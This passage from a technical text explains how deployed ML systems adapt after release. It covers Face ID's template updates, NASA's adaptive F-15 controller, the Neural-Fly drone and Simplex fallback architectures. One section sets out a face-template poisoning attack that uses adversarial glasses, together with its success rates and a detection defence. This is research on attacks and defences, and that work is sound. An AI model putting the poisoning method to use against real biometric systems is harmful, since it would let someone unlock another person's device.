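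The studies don't test a full reset on a fixed schedule, such as RDumb's, against poisoning. Each reset would remove everything the model had learned from an attacker, but an attacker who was still present could start again. If 100 inputs are enough to poison the model and it resets every 1,000 inputs, it could spend up to 90% of its time poisoned, although clean pictures in between would repair some of the harm. More frequent resets would shorten that time but leave the model less chance to adapt. No reset schedule helps against poison that acts through m and s within a single batch, because the model answers that batch before a reset comes.

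## Face ID's changing record of its owner's face

Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone or iPad Pro by recognising its owner's face, has been in everyday use since 2017 and adapts on the device. Apple has published its update rules. Evidence of how those rules can go wrong comes mostly from users' videos and from experiments on other face recognition systems.

### A fixed network and a growing record

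The phone's camera projects over 30,000 infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape, and also takes an infrared picture. Like the voice sensor that learns a wake word, the phone uses a neural network to turn this data into a list of numbers, which Apple calls a mathematical representation. When the owner sets up Face ID, which Apple calls enrolment, the phone stores representations of the face in various poses. At each later unlock attempt, it calculates a new representation and compares it with the stored ones.

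Apple trained the network in advance on over a billion images. *Facial matching security*, a page of Apple's security guide, lists the face data that the phone saves in normal use as the representations from enrolment and from some later unlock attempts. The phone discards the images at once. The list doesn't include changes to the network, so when the owner grows a beard, the record of the face changes but the network presumably doesn't. In 2017 the news site Cult of Mac described new captures as a correction signal for the network, which doesn't fit Apple's description. A software update can replace the network, and Biometric Update's *Apple patents for a secure transition of enrolling biometric templates* describes a patented way to carry the old representations over to a new algorithm.

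Using the phone can't make a fixed network lose its ability to tell faces apart or collapse as Tent did. Drift can only change which faces count as the owner's.

*Multiple enrollments in facial recognition* (Mostafa, Gernoth and Ho, 2019), a patent held by Apple, describes one way to organise such a record using stored references called templates. The templates made at enrolment, six or nine in the patent's examples, stay until someone resets the device, so they serve as a baseline. The phone can later add other templates, which it can also replace. The patent covers possible designs, and the iPhone may work differently.

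### Two update rules

The first rule applies after a successful match. If the new representation is good enough, Face ID may use it for a limited number of further matches and then discard it. This lets the record follow slow changes, such as a growing beard.

The second rule applies when the phone doesn't recognise the face, but the match is better than a certain threshold and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards. Face ID then takes another capture and adds its representation to the record. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the example of an owner who has shaved off a full beard.

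The passcode serves as a label. After a near miss, the phone can't tell from the face alone whether the owner's face has changed or someone else is holding the phone. The correct passcode, which the owner has to type anyway to get in, suggests that it is the owner. Under the first rule, the phone has no such outside check and relies on its own decision that the face matched, much as an image classifier relies on its own predictions in test-time adaptation.

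Mostafa and colleagues' design allows for this difference. A capture that unlocks the phone must resemble the stored face even more closely to become a template. In one variant, the phone also keeps less certain captures for a limited time. The phone tests a new template before adopting it. In the patent's example, it compares the template with the next 50 unlock attempts and adopts it if it matches 45 of them while the weakest enrolment template matches only 40.

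After a passcode, the limit is looser than the one for unlocking, and the trial tests the new template on later failed attempts that also end with the passcode. A template might match 18 out of 20 of these. During the trial, it can unlock the phone for a few days or a week. To catch mistakes, the phone may delete the new template if the old ones start working again within, say, 10 or 15 attempts, because an owner who had really shaved off a beard would keep failing to match them.

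### Updates that expire

According to Apple's current guide, the phone discards data added after a passcode entry if the user stops matching against it, after a finite number of matches, or when the user resets Face ID. Under the first two conditions, the phone removes an addition even if nobody has noticed that it was wrong. RDumb's scheduled resets also work without anyone detecting an error, but they restore the whole classifier at once, whereas Face ID discards individual additions and keeps the rest of the record.

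Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) said that the phone discards the new data "after a finite number of unlocks and if you stop matching against it", whereas the current wording has "or" instead of "and". Read literally, the 2017 wording would let someone keep the data indefinitely by continuing to match against it, while the current wording sets an upper limit. Apple doesn't say whether it changed the software or only corrected the sentence.

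If temporary data only expired, the phone would eventually discard its only record of the new face of an owner who had shaved for good. The first rule may prevent this, since each successful match can supply a fresh representation. But Apple doesn't say whether a match that depends on temporary data can create more temporary data. If it can, later matches could renew a wrong update in the same way.

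### A relative who knows the passcode

The second rule assumes that only the owner enters the passcode. In November 2017, soon after the iPhone X went on sale, two brothers posted a video in which they both unlocked the same phone. According to MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017), they explained in a second video that Face ID had at first rejected the brother who didn't own the phone. It began to accept him after they had entered the passcode several times when Face ID failed to recognize him.

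As an example with invented numbers, suppose the phone unlocks when a new capture is within a distance of 1 from a stored one, and treats a distance between 1 and 1.3 as a near miss.

1. The brother's face is at a distance of 1.2 from the owner's record, so the phone stays locked.
2. He types the passcode. The phone takes another capture of his face and adds it to the record.
3. At his next attempt, his face is 1.2 from the owner's captures but only 0.3 from his own, and the phone unlocks.

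A flatmate whose face is at a distance of 2.5 from the stored record can also open the phone with the passcode, but the phone stores nothing because the face is too different from the owner's. Mostafa and colleagues give this as a reason for having a maximum distance. The limit protects least against people who look like the owner, such as close relatives, who may also be the most likely to know the passcode.

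Cult of Mac's *Cousins trick Face ID into thinking that they're the same person* reports a similar case with third cousins. Face ID rejected one of them until he typed the PIN "just one time", and then kept letting him in. Apple describes only a single passcode entry in its rule, which fits the cousins' account better than the brothers'. Both accounts would fit the patent, in which a new template can work immediately for a few days but needs more matches to last longer. Both are users' own reports, not controlled tests.

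Face ID followed its rule as Apple intended, as BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* argues, but the resulting update was still wrong. The harm is limited at first, because anyone who knows the passcode can open the phone without Face ID. It becomes more serious if the owner later changes the passcode to keep the brother out. Apple doesn't list a new passcode among its reasons for discarding face data, so the owner should reset Face ID as well. Resetting Face ID alone wouldn't be enough, since the brother could use the old passcode to teach the phone his face again.

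Face ID can match the wrong person even without an update. MacRumors (2017) reported on a 10-year-old who unlocked his mother's new iPhone X the first time he looked at it. His parents said that nobody had entered the passcode after a failed attempt. The phone rejected him after his mother enrolled her face again, but let him in after she repeated the enrolment in the original night-time lighting. The fault was probably in the baseline, which letting updates expire can't repair. MacRumors concluded that Face ID had never adjusted to the boy's face. This is plausible for the first unlock but less certain for the later ones, because under the first rule a successful match can add a new representation without a passcode.

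### Poisoning a stored face

Like the image classifiers in the previous section, a system that updates its face templates can learn from poisoned pictures. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied an attacker who doesn't know the passcode and can't alter the stored data, but can stand in front of the camera. The attacker wears specially coloured glasses that make the network's output more like the owner's. The system adds each capture it accepts to the owner's record, which shifts the record towards the attacker until the system accepts the attacker without glasses.

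They tested the attack in simulation on three research networks, not on Face ID, and digitally added the glasses to photographs. The test used 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from a public photo collection, with ten photographs of each victim as the enrolled record. The attacker knew the network and had one other photograph of the victim. An attack counted as a success if the system accepted at least half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses.

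The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against FaceNet, one of the networks. The systems compared a new face with the average of the stored captures, with the nearest capture, or with a boundary that a standard classifier had drawn around the captures.

| Comparison | Weight of stored captures | After 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Equal | 1 | 9 | 77 |
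| Average | More for recent ones | 6 | 55 | 95 |
| Nearest | Equal | 40 | 93 | 95 |
| Nearest | More for recent ones | 86 | 97 | 97 |
| Learned boundary | Equal | 6 | 35 | 81 |
| Learned boundary | More for recent ones | 10 | 49 | 73 |

The nearest-capture rule is so vulnerable because a single bad capture can extend the accepted region. For example, the owner's ten captures might lie at 0 on a line, with the attacker at 1.8 and a system that accepts faces within a distance of 1. Under the nearest-capture rule, one poisoned capture at 1 puts the attacker 0.8 from the record, close enough to be accepted. Under the average rule, the same capture moves the centre only to 0.09. Even if each new capture is as far out as the system will accept, the attacker needs 13 of them to move the centre past 0.8. Giving recent captures more weight makes the centre move faster, much as a higher learning rate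 made the battery model follow its latest readings.

The owner would have little reason to suspect anything, because the poisoned systems rejected them hardly more often than before. Attacks succeeded much less often when the attackers didn't know the network and designed the glasses using a different one. Only about 15% of these attacks succeeded within ten attempts, mostly because the system rejected the captures.

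These success rates don't carry over to the iPhone. Lovisotto and colleagues set the acceptance threshold so that wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally common. For FaceNet with the average rule, both rates were 0.9%, or 9,000 in a million, whereas Apple puts the chance of a random stranger unlocking the phone at less than one in a million. A stricter threshold would limit how far the attacker could go at each step. The simulated systems also used ordinary photographs without depth and kept every accepted capture permanently. The researchers considered this similar to Face ID's updating, but the data Face ID adds expire, which is an important difference.

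### Detecting a steady push

Lovisotto and colleagues' proposed defence looks for updates that keep pushing in the same direction. Let c be the centre of the owner's record and x_i the i-th new capture. The system computes the difference d_i = c − x_i and compares it with the next one:

cos θ = (d_i · d_{i+1}) / (|d_i| |d_{i+1}|)

The result is 1 if both captures lie in the same direction from the centre and 0 if the directions are at right angles. Poisoned captures all lie towards the attacker, so their result tends to be high. If it exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspicious captures.

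With this check, the system detected over 99% of attacks at the second poisoned capture, when it still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's own photographs. However, ordinary changes can also push the record in one direction. With the threshold set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, FaceNet's error rate was 7.7% when the legitimate updates included changes in age, pose, facial hair and glasses, and 14.3% when they involved only glasses and sunglasses. A false alarm does fairly little harm, since the system loses an update and the owner may have to type a passcode. A more serious limitation is that the check needs two captures, while the nearest-capture rule let 40% of attackers in after one.

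Another protection is to add a new capture only if it is close to the enrolment record. In the example on the line, suppose a new capture must be within 0.7 of the enrolled face. The nearest-capture rule can then never accept a face beyond 1.7, so the attacker at 1.8 cannot unlock the phone, however many captures the phone adds. If a new capture only has to be within 0.7 of some stored capture, a second poisoned capture can sit at 1.4, and the attacker can unlock the phone. The patent allows for either method.

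Lovisotto and colleagues object that fixed limits of this kind would also block real changes, such as a new moustache. Face ID's passcode rule partly addresses this by accepting a larger change when there is separate evidence that the owner made it.

### Error rates after adaptation

Apple does not publish the thresholds for matching and updating, the number of matches after which added data expire, or how the phone combines its stored representations. It also gives no error rates for a phone that has been adapting for a month or a year.

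Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person can unlock a phone at less than 1 in 1 million with one enrolled appearance, and at up to 1 in 500,000 with two. The risk is higher for children under 13 and for twins and siblings who look like the owner, but Apple doesn't say by how much. Each temporary representation may also give a stranger another chance to match. This should add less risk than a second appearance does if the new capture closely resembles the old ones, but the published figures don't show how much it adds.

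Apple would have trouble measuring this on customers' phones, because Face ID data normally doesn't leave the device. In 2017 Apple described a diagnostic mode in which customers who had contacted support could record their unlock attempts for seven days and choose which images to send. Starting this mode deleted the existing enrolment, and the customer had to enrol again, so if a bad update had caused the problem, it was deleted before the recording began.

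## NASA's F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight

In the 2000s, NASA let small neural networks adjust the controls of a modified F-15 fighter in flight. It wanted to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without knowing in advance what would break. A wrong correction to an aircraft's controls can overload the structure almost at once, whereas a phone can wait weeks for a bad face update to expire. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings moved to a new angle without the matching transfer of fuel, which changed its stability more than its control system could handle.

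The test aircraft had an extra pair of control surfaces, called canards, in front of the wings. Engineers simulated damage by either locking one of the two stabilators, the moving surfaces of the horizontal tail, or changing how the canards responded to the angle of the oncoming air. The findings on learning come from real flights, many of them in 2006, but engineers tested the worst failures in simulations.

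### From the stick to the control surfaces

When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model first calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would respond. For roll, if the pilot moves the stick sideways by δ and holds it there, the desired roll rate after t seconds is

p = Kδ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

K sets how fast the aircraft should roll, and τ sets how soon it should reach that rate. If τ is 0.25 seconds, the desired rate reaches 95% of its final value after 0.75 seconds. The model for pitch (nose-up and nose-down motion) also specifies how quickly oscillations should die away.

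The research controller then uses a simplified model of the aerodynamics to calculate which surface positions should produce that response. Because the model is never exactly right, the controller also corrects for the difference between the desired and actual motion. The correction depends on the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

If a stabilator jams, the simplified model is badly wrong, and the errors can become larger than ordinary feedback was designed for. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, therefore add corrections of their own. Each is little more than a weighted sum:

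correction = W₁B₁ + W₂B₂ + …

The pitch network has seven inputs: the pitch command, the current error, the accumulated error, a signal from roll, a signal from yaw, a constant, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Bosworth points out that adjusting the weights on the first three is mathematically equivalent to changing the controller's own settings. The network can therefore make the controls react more strongly. This helps if a failure has weakened them, but the aircraft can start to oscillate if they react too strongly.

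### The learning rule

The aircraft has no label for the right correction, but it can measure how far its motion departs from the reference model. Every 0.0125 seconds, the program updates each weight according to

dW/dt = −G(U·B + L·|U|·W)

U is an error signal from the feedback. G is the adaptation gain, which sets how fast the weights change, much like the learning rate in the battery model. The term U·B changes the weights most for inputs that are large when the error is large.

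The term with L limits how large the weights grow. If U stays positive and B stays at 1, the weight moves towards −1/L and stops there, because the two terms cancel. With L = 0.5, for example, it can't go past −2, however long the error lasts. A larger error gets the weight there faster but doesn't change the end point.

Both terms are zero when the error is zero, so a network that has learned to compensate for a jammed stabilator keeps its correction during smooth flight. It also keeps any harmful correction, because the weights don't change until new errors appear.

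### Dead zones and weight caps

Small errors occur even in a healthy aircraft, and a network that kept learning from them would drift needlessly. The engineers therefore flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, with no failures, and set the dead zone for each input at 120% of the largest error they recorded. If that error was 5 units, the network would ignore anything up to 6. In the terms used for the image classifiers, a dead zone is a gate that rejects samples with too little error to be worth learning from.

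A dead zone filters errors by size, whatever their cause. If a pilot moves the stick more abruptly than anyone did in those simulated flights, the error may exceed the dead zone even though nothing is broken.

Each weight also has a fixed upper and lower limit, similar to the 5-unit limit on the pump detector. These limits don't bound the correction itself, which also depends on the inputs. They also don't protect against a computer fault that sends out a command unrelated to the weights.

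The aircraft's flight control system had four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a single research processor with no backup. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, explains that this simplified the software and hardware but made them riskier. The worst likely failure was a hardover, in which a wrong command drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there.

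### An envelope monitor that acted too late

The first safeguard against a hardover was a monitor in the flight control computers. It compared the aircraft's state with a list of limits, and if any value was out of range, it disengaged the network and returned control to the conventional control laws. In the wider of two available envelopes, the angle of attack had to stay between −4 and 12 degrees, the altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, and the normal acceleration, which presses the pilot into the seat, between −2 and 5 g. (Level flight is 1 g.)

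Larson and colleagues simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up. The monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating, and its momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. They don't explain why the monitor acted at 6 g when the listed limit is 5 g. In a similar simulation of roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor didn't disengage the network. The pilot had asked that disengaging the network never change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

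A tighter limit would have acted sooner, but it would also have ruled out ordinary manoeuvres, since the flight tests included turns at 3 and 4 g. The engineers also tried to run a model of the structural loads on board so the monitor could check the stress on the airframe directly. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) reports that the model needed more memory than the flight control processor had. They later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway.

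### The floating limiter

The solution was to check the network's command before it reached the control surfaces. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, describe a "floating limiter", which puts a moving window around the command. Let s be the command, Δ the distance from the command to each edge of a centred window, R the fastest rate at which an edge can move outwards, and dt the length of a time step. At each step the upper edge becomes the smaller of

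s + Δ and previous upper edge + R·dt

The lower edge follows the same rule in the other direction. Within the window, the command can change as fast as it likes, so the network can respond to brief disturbances at full speed. If the command keeps going in one direction faster than the window can follow, it reaches the edge. The limiter then responds in three steps:

1. It clips the command to the edge of the window.
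2. It starts a timer and sends a signal that stops the network from learning.
3. If the command is still at the edge when the time is up, the system disengages the network and returns to the conventional control laws.

If the command moves back inside before then, the timer resets to zero and the network stays engaged. The command can still change after learning stops, because the network's inputs keep changing while its weights stay fixed.

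A single drift rate R wouldn't have suited the whole flight. Before a failure, the network should have little to do, so the engineers wanted a tight limit. Just after a failure it may need a large correction quickly. They therefore used one rate before the failure, another for the first three seconds after it, and a third from then on. For pitch, with the stabilator locked in its normal position, the published rates are 1, 50 and 90 degrees per second cubed. (The network's command is an angular acceleration, in degrees per second squared, so its rate of change has one more "per second".)

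### A pitch command at the edge of the window

This worked example uses Larson and colleagues' published constants for pitch, which are a window constant of 52 degrees per second squared and a permitted time at the edge of 0.1 seconds. They don't say whether 52 is the full width of the window or half of it. The example assumes half, as in Napolitano and colleagues' equations.

Suppose the aircraft is undamaged and the network's command is zero, with the window centred on it. A fault then sends the command to 200 and holds it there. The window's upper edge is at 52, so the limiter passes on only about 52. The edge drifts up at 1 per second, reaching 52.1 after 0.1 seconds. The command is still far above the edge, so the system disengages the network. If the aircraft had followed the commands exactly, its pitch rate would have changed by about 5 degrees per second in those 0.1 seconds, compared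 with 20 without the limiter. If 52 is instead the window's full width, the limiter would pass on only half as much.

A slower fault can stay inside the window and go undetected. Three seconds after a failure, the drift rate rises to 90, so a command that grows by 60 every second never reaches the edge. The pump detector has the same weakness. The designers knew about it and added a fixed pitch limit of 300, which disengages the network immediately. The slow command would reach that limit after five seconds.

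### Simulated hardovers and false alarms

In the simulation where the envelope monitor had let the acceleration reach 10.5 g, the floating limiter held it to about 2.3 g. The results were similar in other simulations where damage was already present. With altered canards, a hardover led to 11 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it. The predicted load on the front of the fuselage was more than twice the design limit without the limiter and well below 80% of that limit with it.

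The timing of the failure also matters, because the same command does more harm in a hard turn than in level flight. Larson and colleagues therefore simulated each manoeuvre many times, inserting the hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If a load exceeded 80% of the design limit in any run, they didn't fly that test unless further simulations with recorded pilot inputs showed a lower load.

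In a few simulations, usually those with the most severe failures, the limiter was too sensitive and disengaged the network almost as soon as it was switched on. In flight, Bomben and colleagues found no unnecessary disengagements during normal piloting, but a few during aggressive flying. Pilots who have to manoeuvre hard after a real failure might therefore lose the network's help when they need it.

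Napolitano and colleagues originally planned to monitor dozens of signals. In their simulations, the network's output revealed one failure that the sum of its weights missed, and the sum revealed another that the output missed. They still reduced the list to six signals because NASA wanted a scheme that was simpler to validate. In the version Larson and colleagues describe, the window applies to the networks' commands.

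The tests also made returning to the conventional control laws look safer than it might be after real damage. In Napolitano and colleagues' scheme, the return switched off the simulated failure, so the conventional laws took over a healthy aircraft. If a stabilator had really jammed, those laws would have had to fly the damaged aircraft, which is the situation the network was meant to help with.

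### Flights with reduced stability

The canards normally move with the angle of attack, which helps keep the aircraft stable. The engineers multiplied this response by a chosen number, the canard multiplier. A multiplier of 1 leaves the aircraft unchanged, and lower values make it less stable. At −1.75, without the network, the aircraft was only just stable.

Bosworth measured stability by the phase margin, which is how much further the control system's corrections could lag behind the aircraft's motion before they started to amplify an oscillation instead of damping it. The margin is measured in degrees, and a full cycle is 360 degrees.

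| Canard multiplier | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | Not flown |

At −1.5 the network restored almost all of the lost phase margin. With adaptation, the strength of the pitch feedback could have dropped by about 44% before the aircraft became unstable, compared with about 18% without adaptation.

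The improvement is smaller in time than in degrees because the critical oscillation is about twice as fast with adaptation, so each degree corresponds to a shorter delay. At −1.5, the tolerable extra delay calculated from Bosworth's figures is about 0.15 seconds without adaptation and 0.21 seconds with it.

The margins with adaptation also apply only after the network had had time to learn. The pilot first flew a series of rolls, turns and other manoeuvres, and Bosworth then calculated the margin with each weight fixed at its average value from the final test. The figures don't show how stable the aircraft was in the first seconds after the failure, when a pilot might need the most help.

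### Weights that kept changing

Ideally, the weights would have settled once the network had compensated for the failure. Some did become steadier, but with the larger failures Bosworth couldn't say that all had converged. To see how further flying would affect them, the pilot repeated a frequency sweep (moving the stick back and forth faster and faster) at a multiplier of −1.5 without resetting the weights.

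The weights changed again, and the one on the pitch command reached its cap of −0.5. The aircraft now followed the reference model more closely, but the pitch controls had become stronger, which reduced the margin against overreaction at high frequencies. The calculated response began to show a peak at about 15 radians per second, or 2.4 cycles per second. Bosworth warns that if the controls kept getting stronger, they could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe.

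The learning rule suggests why the changes went mostly in one direction. When the stick moves too fast for the aircraft to follow, the error mostly has the same sign as the command. A nose-up command makes U and B both positive, and a nose-down command makes both negative. The product U·B is positive either way, so both movements push the weight down instead of cancelling out. The network adapts to the aircraft's normal inability to follow very fast commands as if it were damage, which is a form of overfitting to an unusual manoeuvre.

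Normal flights don't include a frequency sweep, but Bosworth notes that a gust or a sudden turn to avoid a collision might have a similar effect. The safeguards don't address this problem well. The errors are large enough to pass the dead zones, and an oscillation that stays within the limiter's window can pass at full speed. The cap stopped one weight, but the others could still move.

The network learned only from tracking error and had no measure of the stability margin, so it could keep reducing that error while the aircraft moved closer to oscillation. Similarly, the image classifiers became more confident as they became less accurate. Bosworth suggests including the stability margin in the learning, or adjusting the reference model so that it specifies a response the aircraft can safely achieve.

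Larson and colleagues mention a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. The flight results are consistent with it, because a bounded weight can still keep changing and the proof doesn't guarantee a comfortable stability margin. In one of their simulator sessions, four yaw weights kept growing even without a failure, although they remained small and had little effect.

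### When the pilot adapts too

Two test pilots rated the aircraft while flying in close formation or keeping a gunsight on another aircraft. They rated handling on a scale where lower numbers are better. They used a second scale for pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections make the motion worse, and a rating of 1 on that scale means no such tendency.

The results were mixed. With a canard multiplier of −0.5, the network improved one pilot's oscillation rating in formation flight from 4 to 1. With a stabilator locked in its normal position, the other pilot's rating for pitch worsened from 2 to 5 during the gunsight task. Bomben and colleagues conclude that the network somewhat reduced the unwanted link between pitch and roll after a stabilator failure, but made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch. The network did not harm handling when there was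 no failure.

The canard failure was milder than the simulator had predicted, so the network had little to improve. The table of phase margins also shows almost no difference at −0.5.

The network's learning is also hard to separate from the pilot's. In one formation flight with a locked stabilator, the handling improved clearly after about 30 seconds, when the weights had changed a good deal. But the pilots were learning too, and they had practised on small failures before facing larger ones. Bomben and colleagues suggest using guest pilots who face a severe failure without this practice.

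They also report that the system needed a lot of tuning, often in a simulator with a pilot, before it worked well across the range of flight conditions. In their view, this contradicts the promise of robustness against unforeseen failures. If engineers have to tune the network on known failures, its performance on those failures is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

### A drone that adapts twelve coefficients

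A later system, Neural-Fly, also adapts only a small set of numbers in flight, but it prepares more of the model in advance. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, used it to keep a 2.6-kilogram drone on course. It estimates the force of the wind on the drone as

f = φ(x)·a

Here x describes the drone's velocity, orientation and motor commands. A neural network φ turns these into four features, and the coefficients a determine how much each feature contributes to the force. Each of the three directions has four coefficients, making twelve in all. The network is fixed during flight, and only the coefficients change.

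O'Connell and colleagues trained the network on 12 minutes of flight data, two minutes at each of six wind speeds. A drone leans into the wind, so the network could have overfitted by using the angle of lean to identify the wind speed, instead of learning features that apply at any speed. To prevent this, they trained a second network to predict the wind speed from the features, and penalised the first network whenever the prediction was easy.

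In flight, the coefficients follow the rule

da/dt = −λa − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φa − y) + Pφᵀ s

The middle term compares the predicted force φa with the measured force y, which the drone calculates from its acceleration. The last term depends on s, which combines the position and velocity errors. R represents measurement noise, and P adjusts the size of the updates so that the program can quickly change coefficients whose values are still uncertain.

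The damping term −λa always pulls the coefficients towards zero. If λ were 0.1 per second and the other terms were zero, a coefficient would lose half its value in about seven seconds. On the F-15, the restraint worked only while there was an error, so an old correction could persist. Neural-Fly also learns from the error in its force prediction, whereas the F-15 learned only from its error in following the reference model. A command that the drone can't follow still affects the last term, but the middle term keeps pulling the coefficients towards values that match the measured force.

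O'Connell and colleagues prove that the drone's position error shrinks exponentially to within a limit of the form

C₁·|d| + C₂·|ε| + C₃(λ|a| + |da/dt|)

taken at its largest over the flight. Here d is the part of the wind force that the features can't represent, ε is the measurement noise, and da/dt is how fast the ideal coefficients change with the wind. The drone therefore doesn't have to track perfectly for the guarantee to hold, but the limit grows if the wind changes quickly or the network is a poor fit. The damping adds to the error too, through λ|a|, so it isn't free.

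The table shows the drone's mean position error in centimetres as it flew figures of eight in a wind tunnel. INDI is an established method that estimates the disturbing force directly. "Without learned features" means Neural-Fly's update rule without the trained network.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Standard nonlinear controller | INDI | Without learned features | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
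| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind. Its training data only covered winds up to 6.1 metres per second. Caltech's *Rapid Adaptation of Deep Learning Teaches Drones to Survive Any Weather* notes that the strongest test wind was twice as fast and suggests that the system can cope with harsher weather than it was trained on. The table supports this, although the learned features reduced the error by less in the strongest wind (22%) than in still air (42%).

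Features learned on a smaller drone of a different design worked almost as well, with errors of 3.4 to 9.4 centimetres. Neural-Fly's mean error was 7.5 centimetres outdoors, in a gentle breeze and with satellite positioning. The comparison didn't include the trained network with its coefficients frozen, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting them in flight.

All of this ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, the same kind of small computer that Danilowski and colleagues used for image classifiers. The program calculated a new command every 20 milliseconds, or 50 times a second. Each calculation took about 10 milliseconds, including 3.5 for the network and 3 for updating the coefficients. O'Connell and colleagues argue that retraining the whole network this often would be impossible on board, and that it could produce unpredictable outputs that make the drone unstable.

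Neural-Fly relies on its update rule for stability and doesn't use a separate monitor like the floating limiter. The stability proof assumes the drone can produce the forces the controller commands, and O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near the motors' limits needs more research. They tested the drone in wind but not with damage. In a later thesis, O'Connell (2023) extended the method to drones that have spare motors and lose one completely.

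## Robots that learn behind a verified backup controller

Neural-Fly changes only twelve coefficients in flight, few enough for a stability proof. A robot that learns to walk may change thousands of network parameters, and engineers can't verify each new version before it runs. The Simplex architecture addresses this by letting an unverified controller run only while a simpler, verified one could still return the robot to a safe state.

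A Simplex system has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The high-performance controller normally drives, but the monitor switches to the simple one before the robot enters a state from which the simple one couldn't recover. This is the sandbox with a fallback controller described earlier. Its inventors designed it for trying out new control software on safety-critical machines. More recently, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose it as a layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

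### Why the switch has to come early

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe a simulated rover whose backup controller starts by braking as hard as it can. From a speed v, with a maximum deceleration a, the rover stops within a distance of

v²/(2a)

This rover can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. It has to stay 0.2 metres away from obstacles, and Phan and colleagues add 0.01 metres for the blind spots between its sensors. The backup can therefore rescue the rover only if the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

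d ≥ 0.21 + v²/3.2

This gives 0.41 metres at the top speed of 0.8 metres per second, and 0.26 metres at half that speed. The states that satisfy the condition form the backup's recoverable region.

The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, during which the rover can travel 0.08 metres. Suppose it is driving at full speed, 0.45 metres from a wall. The backup could still stop it in time. If the monitor waits for one more step, however, only 0.37 metres remain. Braking takes 0.20 of those, and the rover ends up 0.17 metres from the wall, which is too close. Phan and colleagues therefore simulate the network's next command before carrying it out, and switch if the result would lie outside the recoverable region. A rover holding full speed towards a wall has to switch at any distance under 0.49 metres. (NASA's F-15 needed its limiter for the same reason, because a monitor that waits for the boundary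 acts too late.)

A walking robot has more to watch than one distance and one speed. Let s be the list of its deviations from the desired state, such as errors in height, speed and heading. A safety envelope combines them into a single condition:

sᵀPs ≤ 1

The matrix P sets the weight of each deviation and each pair of deviations. The states that satisfy the condition form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, which must fit inside the robot's safety limits.

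For example, a cart balancing a pole might have 0.9 metres of track on either side, with the pole allowed to lean by up to 0.8 radians. If we ignore the speeds, one possible envelope is

(x/0.9)² + (θ/0.8)² ≤ 1

A cart 0.6 metres off centre with a lean of 0.5 radians scores 0.84 and is inside the envelope. A cart 0.85 metres off centre with a lean of 0.75 radians scores 1.77 and is outside, even though neither value breaks its own limit. The envelope is useful only if the backup controller can keep the robot inside it, and drawing an ellipse within the limits doesn't ensure that.

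### A student, a teacher and a coordinator

Cao, Mao and colleagues built such a system for a robot that keeps learning (*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, 2024). They call the learning controller the student, the verified one the teacher, and the monitor the coordinator.

The student uses reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to earn more. It first trains in a simulator and then continues on the robot. Its command has two parts:

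a_student = a_network + Fs

The matrix F comes from a simplified physics model and stays fixed, so Fs is an ordinary feedback correction. Learning changes only the network's part, and engineers can limit how large that part gets.

Part of the reward compares the robot's actual value of sᵀPs at the next moment with the value the physics model predicts for that moment if the fixed part acts alone. The student gets a higher reward when it keeps the robot closer to the centre of the envelope. The rest of the reward can cover other goals, such as saving energy.

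The teacher has a more detailed physics model and only has to keep the robot safe. It picks a target between the robot's current state and the centre of the envelope, then calculates a feedback rule that should bring the robot there. This means solving a set of matrix inequalities, which takes a standard solver 10 to 40 milliseconds. If the physics model is accurate enough, at most a fixed fraction β of the squared distance to the target remains after each step. With β = 0.8, at most 11% remains after ten steps.

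The teacher's proof also requires a region around the target to fit inside the envelope. The region must reach the robot's current state, so if the target is too near the centre, the region becomes too large to fit. The target therefore has to lie partway between the current state and the centre.

The coordinator hands control to the teacher when

sᵀPs ≥ ε

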